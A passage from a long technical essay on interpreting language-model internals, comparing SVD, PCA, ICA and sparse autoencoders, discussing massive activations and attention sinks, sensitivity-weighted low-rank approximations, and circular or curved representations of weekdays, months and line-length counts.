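| Three at 120°, never together, on a third each | no preferred axes | no preferred axes | at most two directions | all three |

The penalty also treats rare features better than SVD does. If x = s f for a single feature f in the dictionary, the best strength is c = s − α/2, or zero if that is negative. A feature of strength 10 on one token in 10,000 has the same energy, 0.01, as a feature of strength 0.1 on every token, so SVD ranks them equally. With α = 0.2, an SAE would represent the rare feature at a strength of 9.9 and the constant one not at all. The rare feature still contributes little to the training loss, so the SAE may be slow to learn it.

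Sparse coding looks better in the table than in practice, because nobody knows the right number of entries. If two orthogonal features are often active together, representing them with separate entries requires a total strength of 2, while a single entry for the combination requires only 1.41. An SAE with spare entries will therefore tend to learn the combination as if it were a feature. Barez and colleagues describe a related failure called absorption. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes part of its direction.

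SAEs also give up some of the advantages of SVD. The penalty shrinks all the strengths, which worsens the reconstruction, though newer versions avoid this by limiting the number of active features directly. Training takes a lot of compute, and the result depends on the random starting point. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds often share fewer than half of their features, and that the shared ones tend to be frequent and have clear meanings. Mathematical guarantees of recovery require the true directions to be close enough to orthogonal, which may well be false in a language model.

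These assumptions lead to different answers on the same activations. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the closest direction in a public SAE for the same layer, and most matches were only moderate. Among the components they examined by hand, the middle case in each model had a cosine similarity of 0.42 to 0.44, and the best had 0.68 to 0.75. So at least one of the two methods must be returning many directions that aren't features.

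### Why attention weights are a different case

There is a better theoretical argument for reading the singular vectors of weights as features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) study the query-key matrix Ω of an attention head. The head uses Ω to compute a score, rᵀΩs, for a query token with activation r and a key token with activation s. The higher the score, the more the query token attends to the key token.

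They added an attention head to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues and trained the head to attend whenever one feature was present in the query and another in the key. With 20 features in ten dimensions, Ω had one large singular value after training. The corresponding left singular vector lined up with the query feature and the right one with the key feature. In a larger network with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, and all 20 lined up with singular vectors, in order of how much attention each pair was supposed to attract.

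To state their theorem, let

C = f_1f_1ᵀ + f_2f_2ᵀ + … + f_mf_mᵀ.

For a unit vector u, uᵀCu is the sum of the squared cosines between u and all the features, so it measures how crowded that direction is. If the head should respond to a single pair of features, then by the theorem, training gives Ω rank one. Its singular vectors are proportional to C⁻¹f, where f is the query or key feature and C covers the features on that side. For two features at 60°, C⁻¹f_1 is proportional to f_1 − ½f_2, the same vector that ICA uses to measure the first feature without interference. If the features are isotropic (every direction is equally crowded), C is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vectors are exactly the features.

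An assumption about what the head should learn limits the theorem's generality. The proof defines the target attention pattern using the vectors C⁻¹f, then shows that training recovers them. The assumption is reasonable, because these vectors are the least-squares solution for making the head respond to one pair and ignore the rest.

A second theorem covers nearly isotropic features, but its guarantee is weak. Even if the crowding deviates from perfect evenness by at most 10% on both sides, the singular vectors could be up to 52° from the features. Real models are far outside this range. Franco and colleagues used the directions of an SAE in place of GPT-2's unknown features and found that the most crowded direction was 11 to 56 times as crowded as the average, depending on the layer. They then trained heads on toy features with similar unevenness, and the average cosine between features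 and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. Multiplying the singular vectors by C to undo the distortion improved the match.

In real language models, they tested the match between singular vectors and features indirectly. If an attention head's singular vectors match the features it responds to, a few of them should account for its attention on any given pair of tokens. In the heads of Pythia-160M that handle a task about identifying people in a sentence, one to four singular vectors were typically enough by the end of training. The pattern disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random. The largest contributions often came from the vectors with the smallest singular values, so keeping only the top vectors would have missed them.

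None of this carries over to the SVD of activations. Training shapes a head's weights around the features that the head needs, whereas activations contain every feature of the token, whether the head uses it or not. In the setting of the theorem, each feature is present independently with probability p and strength 1, and Franco and colleagues derive the second-moment matrix of the activations as

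M = p(1 − p) C + p² mmᵀ,

where m is now the sum of all the feature directions. The second term is the contribution of the mean, which centring removes.

If the features are isotropic, the first term is a multiple of the identity matrix, so PCA has no preferred axes and plain SVD can find only the direction of the mean. In the toy network without a head, the 20 features form ten opposite pairs, so the mean is zero and plain SVD has no preferred direction either. An SVD of the activations therefore cannot identify the features in this network, even though isotropy makes the weights line up exactly with them.

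If the features aren't isotropic, the two methods treat directions that many features share in opposite ways. The weights involve C⁻¹, which reduces the influence of these directions, while the activations involve C, so PCA puts the most widely shared direction first, even if no single feature points along it.

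## Does a high-variance direction matter to the model?

PCA puts the direction of greatest variance first, but later layers may barely respond to it and may respond strongly to a direction along which the activations hardly vary. You can't predict how a reconstruction error will change a model's behaviour without knowing how the rest of the model responds to that error.

### From squared error to changed output

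Let L be some quantity you care about in the output, such as the model's loss on the next token, and let g be the gradient of L with respect to one token's activation. If a reconstruction changes the activation by a small vector e, L changes by approximately g · e. Now suppose the reconstruction drops one direction v, replacing the token's coordinate on v with the average. If c is the token's deviation from the mean, then

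change in L ≈ −(v · c)(g · v).

Here v · c is how far the activation moves along v, and g · v is how sensitive L is to that movement. Squared reconstruction error depends on the movement but not on the sensitivity.

For example, suppose the activations have variance 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and L changes by 0.01 per unit of movement along the high-variance direction and by 1 per unit along the other. Dropping the high-variance direction causes an average squared error of 100 in the activations, but an average squared change in L of only 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. For the low-variance direction, both are 1. PCA with one component would keep the high-variance direction and explain 99% of the variance, but it would drop the direction that accounts for 99% of the average squared change in L.

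Over many tokens, the average squared change is the mean of (v · c)²(g · v)². This equals variance times average squared sensitivity only if the squared movement, (v · c)², and the squared sensitivity, (g · v)², are uncorrelated across tokens. In a transformer they are probably correlated, because each block first rescales a token's vector to a fixed length. If a token's vector is 1,000 times longer than usual, a given change to it has about a thousandth of the usual effect on the next block's input. So the next block is least sensitive on the tokens that contribute most to the variance.

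The approximation also breaks down for large changes. The vector (1000, 3) becomes roughly (1, 0.003) when rescaled to length one. Raising its first coordinate to 1,500 causes a squared error of 250,000 but moves the rescaled vector by only 0.001. Setting the first coordinate to zero instead turns the rescaled vector into (0, 1), a completely different input, even though extrapolating from the first change would suggest that this is nearly harmless.

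### Massive activations and attention sinks

Language models do produce vectors like this. Massive activations are extreme values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token or a delimiter, and they can exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise in Llama and Qwen models, counting each attention module and each MLP as a separate block. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the residual stream. Most later blocks add 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates, so the values persist until a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, with 72 blocks, the values appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72.

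An MLP block usually writes them. In Llama 2 7B, the block's output on an affected coordinate is close to λ(s · h)², where h is the normalised input, s is a unit vector and λ is a large constant. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same s, so an input close to s makes them all large together, in almost fixed ratios. The massive part of every such token therefore lies along roughly the same direction in activation space, and a single principal component can capture nearly all of it.

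These tokens tend to become attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant, and a sink can absorb the surplus. After normalisation, tokens with massive activations all look nearly the same to the attention module, so heads can learn to give that one vector a high score. Sun and colleagues describe these vectors as implicit parameters of the model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) supports this description, reporting that massive activations don't form if the architecture already includes learnable attention biases. Sun and colleagues could suppress either massive activations or sinks by changing the model's design, without making it worse at language modelling.

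### How much variance they account for

A few tokens can dominate a layer's variance. If 1% of tokens have a coordinate of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have 0, the variance along it is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If the layer has 768 dimensions and the variance is 1 in each of the other 767 directions, that direction accounts for 93% of the total.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, published in November 2026, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan found that PC1 holds 70% to 99.9% of the middle-layer variance in ten language models. The share was lowest in Gemma-2-9B and highest in Qwen-2.5-7B, even though under 2% of the tokens in Qwen had unusually long activations. They also tracked the variance through the whole of the much smaller Pythia-160M and compared it with the variance in three untrained copies on the same text.

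| Activations (layers numbered from 0) | PC1, trained | PC2, trained | PC1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 2.0% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 64.0% | 1.9% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9–4.1% |

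The untrained copies have the same architecture and received the same text, so training must have created the dominant direction. The steep rise and long plateau also match the life cycle that Sun and colleagues found in larger models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports further evidence from LLaMA3 8B. Removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the opening token eliminated the attention sinks and stopped the energy of the activations from collapsing into a few directions.

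Excluding the first token position lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, much as it does in Llama-3.1-8B. It barely changes the share in Qwen-2.5-7B, because later tokens have massive activations too. Even in Llama, the drop depends on the special marker that normally opens each text. When Delisle and Tan ran the model without that marker and excluded the first position, PC1 still explained 91% of the variance, presumably because other tokens had become sinks.

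PC1's share of the variance also depends on passage length. In a middle layer of Pythia-160M, PC1 held 88% of the variance with passages of 128 tokens but 33% with passages of 2,049. The longer passages have one-sixteenth as many opening tokens per token of text, and PC1's variance relative to everything else fell about 14-fold. A large part of PC1's share therefore reflects how often a passage begins.

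### How 99.96% can miss a third of the rest

A dominant component also distorts the usual score for reconstructions. Let w_1 be PC1's share of the variance and U the fraction of all variance that a reconstruction fails to explain. Split each activation's deviation from the mean, and each reconstruction error, into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. Squared lengths at right angles add up, so

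U = w_1U_1 + (1 − w_1)U_rest,

where U_1 is the unexplained fraction along PC1 and U_rest is the unexplained fraction outside it. If the reconstruction gets PC1 almost exactly right, U_1 is close to zero and

U_rest ≈ U × 1/(1 − w_1).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w_1 is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on this model explained 99.96% of the variance. The unexplained 0.037%, multiplied by 890, is 33% of the variance outside PC1. The factor is 32 for GPT-2 and 3.3 for Gemma-2-9B. Across nine models, the formula agreed with direct measurement to within 0.2%. For PCA the formula is exact, because PCA reconstructs PC1 perfectly.

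Their remedy is to subtract the mean, remove each activation's projection onto PC1, and train the SAE on what is left. They add the mean and the projection back before the language model continues. This reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. It also made the learned features more reproducible. Among the 50 features whose removal did the most damage, the share that reappeared in a second training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

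You don't need to rerun PCA after removing PC1, since PC2 and the later components are already the principal components of what remains. You only need to report their share of the variance outside PC1. However, a feature that overlaps with PC1 will lose the part that lies along it.

Another option is to leave out the longest activations. In Qwen3-8B, excluding the 0.8% of activations that were more than five times the median length lowered PC1's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. This is sensible for studying ordinary tokens but poorly suited to building a replacement for the activations, because SAEs trained on filtered data reconstructed the excluded kind of token very badly.

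Learned directions can be more useful even when they reconstruct the activations less accurately. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) gave every direction equal variance before training SAEs. In one common type of SAE, variance explained fell from 81% to 77%, while the accuracy of classifiers that used a single learned feature rose from 76% to 81%.

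### Dominant and also essential

PC1 is not useless to the model. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's coordinate on PC1 with a constant and measured the model's average next-token loss. They also tried a separate constant for each position in the text and removed other directions for comparison.

| Model | Unedited | PC1 set to overall mean | PC1 set to mean for its position | PC2 removed | Random direction removed |
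|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

Setting PC1 to its overall mean damages every model and ruins Qwen. Llama recovers completely if PC1 is instead set to its average at each position, so it needs a large value at the start of the text, but that value doesn't have to depend on the content. Qwen recovers only partly, probably because its later massive activations occur at different positions in different texts. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Setting massive activations to zero seriously harmed the model, while setting them to their average over many inputs made almost no difference.

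PC1 contains very little information about meaning. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, emotion and news topics from Qwen's activations. Average accuracy was 86.2% with the full activations, 86.3% without PC1 and 38.7% with PC1 alone. If PC1 is a feature at all, it represents something like "this token is a sink".

Removing PC2, by contrast, makes no difference in Qwen and lowers the loss in Gemma-2-9B, so the direction with the second-highest variance can be unnecessary for predicting this text. Even when a direction is essential, its natural strength is not always the best one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that eliminating attention sinks consistently made models worse, but weakening them moderately made models better.

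Some directions affect a model's predictions only indirectly, so judging them by the unembedding matrix alone can understate their importance. This matrix, which scores the possible next tokens, barely responds to certain directions even though activations can have large components along them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that removing some of these directions in Gemma 2 2B strongly changed how uncertain the model's predictions were. For the most influential direction, the effect shrank when they held the scale of the final normalisation fixed. Presumably this direction lengthens the activation vector, so normalisation shrinks the vector's other components.

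### Keeping 95% of the variance and losing the model

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) projected GPT-2's activations onto their top principal components in blocks 3 to 8, then ran the rest of the forward pass. It reports the results in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 47 means the average loss is the same as if the model gave 47 tokens, including the correct one, equal probability.

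| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

The factor 1/(1 − w_1) explains part of this. Salfati reports that two dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping eight dimensions loses about half of the remaining 10%, keeping 64 loses a tenth of it, and keeping 256 loses 1%. We would expect losing half of this ordinary variation to ruin a model's predictions, but it is more surprising that perplexity triples with 256 dimensions, when only 1% is lost.

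Salfati fitted the components on only 8,192 tokens from 32 passages and measured perplexity on 16 samples, but recommends at least 1,000 for serious evaluation. The rise in perplexity from 47 to 3,441 is far too large to be a sampling accident, but the exact numbers are uncertain. The 256 dimensions may also fit those 32 passages better than new text, in which case the test overstates the harm of keeping the true top 256 dimensions.

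The paper's explanation is less convincing than its measurements. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity. He adds a little noise along each of the 768 directions, finds that average sensitivity is about the same for all of them, and concludes that importance is spread broadly, with no direction safe to discard. But if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be proportional to variance and just as concentrated, so PCA would be the right way to choose which directions to keep. The harm from discarding the rest could still be large in absolute terms, since 5% of an enormous variance may be a lot.

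Averaging squared movement and squared sensitivity separately may have hidden how they vary together across tokens. Suppose that along some direction, 1% of tokens have a squared movement of 1,000,000 and a squared sensitivity of 0.000001, while both numbers are 1 for all other tokens. The average squared movement is about 10,000 and the average squared sensitivity is about 1, so multiplying the averages gives an importance of roughly 10,000. Multiplying within each token before averaging gives exactly 1. Massive activations followed by normalisation should produce a similar pattern. Also, as the vector (1000, 3) illustrated, the effect of adding a little noise to a component is a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

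Salfati also compared the high-variance directions in a larger model, Mistral 7B, with the directions that best predict its last block. The predictive directions came from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in one layer that correlate best with directions in another. The top 128 directions of each kind overlapped by only 4%. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of the model's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, so a direction's variance seems to have had almost no relation to how well it predicts the last block. However, CCA rescales activations to remove differences in variance, so the low overlap isn't strong evidence about which directions the model uses.

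### A norm that includes sensitivity

None of this contradicts the Eckart–Young theorem, which holds for whatever matrix you give it. You can build sensitivity into that matrix. Choose a d-by-d positive definite matrix M and count an error e on one token as eᵀMe instead of eᵀe. Summed over all tokens, the error is

‖(A − B)M^{1/2}‖_F² = ‖AM^{1/2} − BM^{1/2}‖_F²,

where M^{1/2} is the symmetric square root of M. Since M^{1/2} is invertible, BM^{1/2} has the same rank as B and can be any matrix of that rank. The ordinary theorem then gives the best choice of BM^{1/2}, namely the truncated SVD of AM^{1/2}. Undoing the multiplication gives the answer:

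B = (AM^{1/2})_k M^{−1/2}.

The minimum error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values of AM^{1/2}. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the right weight is M = diag(0.0001, 1). This gives weighted energies of 0.01 and 1, so the low-variance direction comes first.

As with standardised data, measuring and reconstructing require different vectors. If v is a right singular vector of AM^{1/2}, you measure a token's coordinate for v by taking the dot product of its activation with M^{1/2}v, and you reconstruct the activation by summing multiples of M^{−1/2}v over the singular vectors.

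A natural choice for M is the average of ggᵀ over many tokens, known as the empirical Fisher information matrix. If the same error e occurs on every token, eᵀMe is then the average squared change in L, to first order. This choice also removes the arbitrary dependence on the scale of each coordinate. If you multiply a coordinate by ten and the next layer compensates, its gradient falls by a factor of ten and the weighted error stays the same.

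M can also come from downstream weights. If the next operation multiplies activations by a matrix W, setting M = WWᵀ makes the weighted error equal to the squared error in that operation's output, ‖AW − BW‖_F². If W maps some directions to zero, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes M invertible. *BALF* (2025) uses the same principle to compress layers by choosing the low-rank version that best preserves a layer's outputs instead of its weights.

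Methods for compressing weight matrices often weight the approximation error by its estimated effect on the loss. *LSVD* (2026) distinguishes three methods: plain SVD; activation-aware SVD, which reduces the error in a layer's output; and loss-aware SVD, which works in a space weighted by an estimate of the loss's curvature. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) proves a corresponding theorem for weights. If the Fisher matrix factorises into one matrix for each side of the weight matrix, the best low-rank weights come from multiplying the weight matrix by a factor on each side and taking the truncated SVD of the result.

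Using a single M is appropriate only if a given error is equally harmful on every token, which is false for massive activations. In the example with 1% of extreme tokens, the 99% of ordinary tokens would determine M, and the extreme ones would still dominate the weighted SVD. You can also weight tokens individually by multiplying each row of A by its own number before the SVD and dividing by it afterwards. But if each token has its own full matrix M, there is generally no closed-form solution like this.

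Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, do pair each activation with its own gradient. They look for a projection P that minimises the average of (gᵀ(I − P)x)², the squared first-order change in the loss. Their solution is a generalised eigenvalue problem built from the covariances of activations and gradients. Since the objective involves products of four quantities and covariances involve only two, the solution is presumably an approximation. It still worked better than plain SVD in tests on Mistral 7B at half the original rank:

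| Version of Mistral 7B | MMLU (general knowledge) | LAMA (recalling facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 54.1% |
| Plain SVD of activations | 51.5% | 42.8% |
| Gradient-aligned method | 57.8% | 50.4% |

Plain SVD raised the perplexity only from 5.24 to 6.12, so it preserved fluent prediction much better than factual recall. Shihab and colleagues infer that facts tend to lie in low-variance directions to which the loss is highly sensitive. But gradients added little in layers where they were only weakly related to activations, and the researchers recommend plain SVD for those layers because it requires less computation.

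### Using gradients to find features

Interpretability researchers have used the same quantities to search for directions. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) combines activations with Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives from one layer to the next, to find directions relevant to the computation. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) averages JᵀJ over 8,000 particle events, where J is the Jacobian of the model's output, and ranks directions by eigenvalue. It counts only directions that reappear in an independent set of events. This ranking measures how sensitive the output is to each direction but not how much the original activations vary along it, although the method does standardise the activations first.

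An early and simpler approach keeps the singular vectors and changes only their order. Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, applied SVD to the activations of image classifiers. For each singular vector v and image, they multiplied the coordinate of the activation a on v by the coordinate of the gradient g on v, then averaged the product (a · v)(g · v) over the images. For classifiers with many classes, they compared the average for one class with the distribution over the others, then kept the highest-ranked vectors for that class.

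Re-ranking takes little compute, and it can promote a useful low-variance vector that a truncated SVD would have dropped. But the products can be positive or negative, so they can cancel in a simple average. A direction that raises the output on half of the images and lowers it equally on the other half would score zero, even though it affects the output on every image. Re-ranking also can't correct a vector's direction, whereas a weighted SVD can return different directions.

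Neither method guarantees that an important direction represents a single property. The top-ranked vector for police vans in the image classifier Inception V3 responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws. To get separate vectors for the graphics of the police logo and for dog fur, Graziani and colleagues had to cluster the images with the largest coordinates on that vector and use each cluster's average activation as a new direction.

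## What if a feature is a circle, a curve or a cluster?

One singular vector can mix several properties, such as police logos and dog fur. A single property can also need several directions. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, which a straight line can't represent because it would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends.

### What SVD does with a circle

Suppose a model stores the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and every day is equally common. If e_1 and e_2 are perpendicular unit vectors in the circle's plane, day j has the activation

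a_j = cos(2πj/7) e_1 + sin(2πj/7) e_2.

Over the seven days, the squared cosine and the squared sine both average ½, and the product of cosine and sine averages zero. The second-moment matrix is therefore

M = ½ e_1e_1ᵀ + ½ e_2e_2ᵀ.

SVD finds the right plane, but the two singular values are equal, so the axes within it are arbitrary. Neither axis is much use alone. For example, if v_1 points towards Monday, then Tuesday and Sunday both have a coordinate of 0.62 on it, and a rank-one reconstruction makes them identical.

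Unequal frequencies break the tie in a misleading way. If Monday occurs twice as often as each of the other days, v_1 points exactly at Monday, whether or not you subtract the mean. Someone who looked at the tokens with the largest coordinates along v_1 would find a convincing "Monday direction", even though this model stores Monday the same way as every other day.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a criterion for when a circle should not be treated as two ordinary features, a cosine and a sine. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and features for different breeds of dog might never be active together. A circle can't be split in either way, because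 a coordinate of 0.62 on one axis leaves only two possible values on the other. Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come.

### Weekdays and months in language models

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and applied PCA to each set of reconstructions. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups contained the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. The circles were usually clearest in PC2 and PC3. PC1 measured how strongly the group was active, which changed the circle's radius, so the shape was closer to a cone. The paper's main text doesn't report how much of the variance the plotted components explained.

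Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B did about as well. At many layers, the activations at the day or month token formed a circle in their top two principal components. GPT-2 has circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so a circle in the activations is not enough for a model to compute with it.

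For the intervention, they kept the top five components at the day token and trained a linear probe to map them to the correct point on a circle. They replaced that point with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation at that token.

The probe alone would be weak evidence of a circle. If the activations differed only by day, the seven mean vectors would span six dimensions after centring. A linear probe on five principal components could then fit a circle with the days in random order and still explain 83% of the circle's variance on average, or 45% for the 12 months. The plane from the sparse autoencoder is stronger evidence because it was not fitted to a circle, yet intervening in it also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, this intervention shifted the score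 difference between the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the plane from the principal components. When Engels and colleagues applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the sparse autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, but the principal-component plane gave 0.03. They also moved the activation across a grid of points in the sparse autoencoder's plane, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

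The models might use the whole circle or only seven points on it, one for each day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous scale of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduces these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but rejects this interpretation. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

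Gupta and colleagues also used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering the day token halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering it the same distance along a late–early direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the representation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between the days. In this model, at least, the weekdays look more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than positions on a continuous one.

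### A count that bends through six dimensions

A curve can span many more dimensions than a circle and still have only one degree of freedom. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found such a curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while studying how the model handles text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

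The researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 separately for each character count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 mean vectors. The top six components held 95% of the variance. Plotted on the first three, the means form a twisting curve that resembles a helix. The 95% refers only to variance among the means, and averaging had already removed most of the variation that doesn't depend on the count. The researchers had decided to group activations by character count after noticing dictionary features that were active at particular positions in a line, so the variable was not found by PCA.

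Gurnee and colleagues explain that a single direction would be a poor way to represent the character count, even though a linear probe predicts it with an R² of 0.985. To fit 150 counts along a line, the model would need either very long vectors or very small steps between counts, and normalisation would squeeze the long vectors together. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

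The extra dimensions also let certain attention heads rotate the curve to compare the current character count with the length of earlier lines. In the residual stream, the cosine between the probe directions for the count and for the line width is at most about 0.25. One such head's query and key weights make the direction for a given count almost parallel to the direction for a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together represent how many characters remain on the line. That estimate forms a simpler curve, with 92% of its variance in two components.

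Two interventions show that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Removing its top components greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. The baseline was removing a random subspace of the same size. The researchers also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the mean vector for that count and added the mean for another count. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This substitution is stronger evidence than the removal because it tests whether particular positions on the curve stand for particular counts.

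### Why smooth data produce waves

PCA can also produce loops and waves that nobody would want to call features. To see why, suppose n items are arranged in a loop, and let G = AAᵀ hold the dot products between their activations. If the dot product of two items depends only on how far apart they are in the loop, then G_ij = g(i − j), with g(−m) = g(m). Each row of G is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes G a circulant matrix.

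Multiply G by a wave whose j-th entry is cos(2πkj/n). Entry i of the result is

g(0) cos(2πki/n) + g(1) cos(2πk(i − 1)/n) + … + g(n − 1) cos(2πk(i − n + 1)/n).

Expand each cosine with cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y. The sine terms cancel because g is symmetric, which leaves λ_k cos(2πki/n), where

λ_k = g(0) + g(1) cos(2πk/n) + … + g(n − 1) cos(2πk(n − 1)/n).

The wave is therefore an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_k, and so is the corresponding sine wave. Since the eigenvectors of AAᵀ are the left singular vectors of A, the items' coordinates on the principal components are sine and cosine waves, usually in pairs with equal singular values. (Centring only removes the constant wave, k = 0.) If the similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the most variance. The items then go round a circle once in PC1 and PC2, twice in PC3 and PC4, and so on. *Physical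 meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same link to Fourier waves for physical systems on a grid.

For example, suppose 12 unit vectors are arranged in a loop, and each has a dot product of ½ with its two neighbours and 0 with all the others. The eigenvalues of their Gram matrix are λ_k = 1 + cos(2πk/12). After centring, the vectors form a perfect circle when projected onto the first two components, but those components account for only 37% of the variance. The next two account for 30%, and it takes eight components to exceed 95%. The centred vectors span ten dimensions, even though each vector is determined by a single number, its position in the loop.

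Keeping only the slow waves also creates ripples, where distant items become slightly similar or slightly opposed. Gurnee and colleagues found these ripples in the character counts and reproduced them by projecting an idealised circle of 150 vectors onto its top five eigenvectors. The weights of their trained probes show the same ripples, so PCA can't be the only cause. The researchers argue that a model forced to pack many positions into a few dimensions would have ripples even without PCA.

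PCA can produce a smooth curve even when the items don't form a loop or mean anything. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a path in which each point is the previous one plus an independent random step. If the space has far more dimensions than the path has steps, then for long walks the k-th component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for PC1 and 15% for PC2. After t of n steps, the coordinate on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Plotting one component against another therefore gives a Lissajous curve, the shape traced by two oscillations at right angles. For PC1 and PC2, this curve is a parabola.

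Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of a network's weights during training, but activations could produce the same parabola. If successive layers added unrelated updates of similar size to a token's residual stream, PCA on the token's vectors across layers would show roughly this curve, which could easily be mistaken for an orderly sequence of processing stages.

Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. In a 2023 paper, M. Shinn named such components "phantom oscillations". As Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, they appear when PCA is applied to signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another. A toy example in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifts do this. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), scaled by a_i and shifted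 by a small time τ_i. To a first approximation, neuron i's response is

y_i(t) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_iτ_i z′(t).

The neurons encode only one quantity, and without the shifts their responses would lie along one direction. But the shifts add a second principal component, which follows the signal's rate of change.

### Circles that come from language statistics

Months form a circle in language models, and recent work suggests that the statistics of text are enough to produce it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends mainly on the time between them. The matrix of these statistics is therefore close to circulant. Word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur near each other, approximately learn the matrix's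 top eigenvectors, so the months end up on a circle. Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. Both predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed all the statistics on months occurring together. Other words carry enough information about the time of year. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" didn't help.

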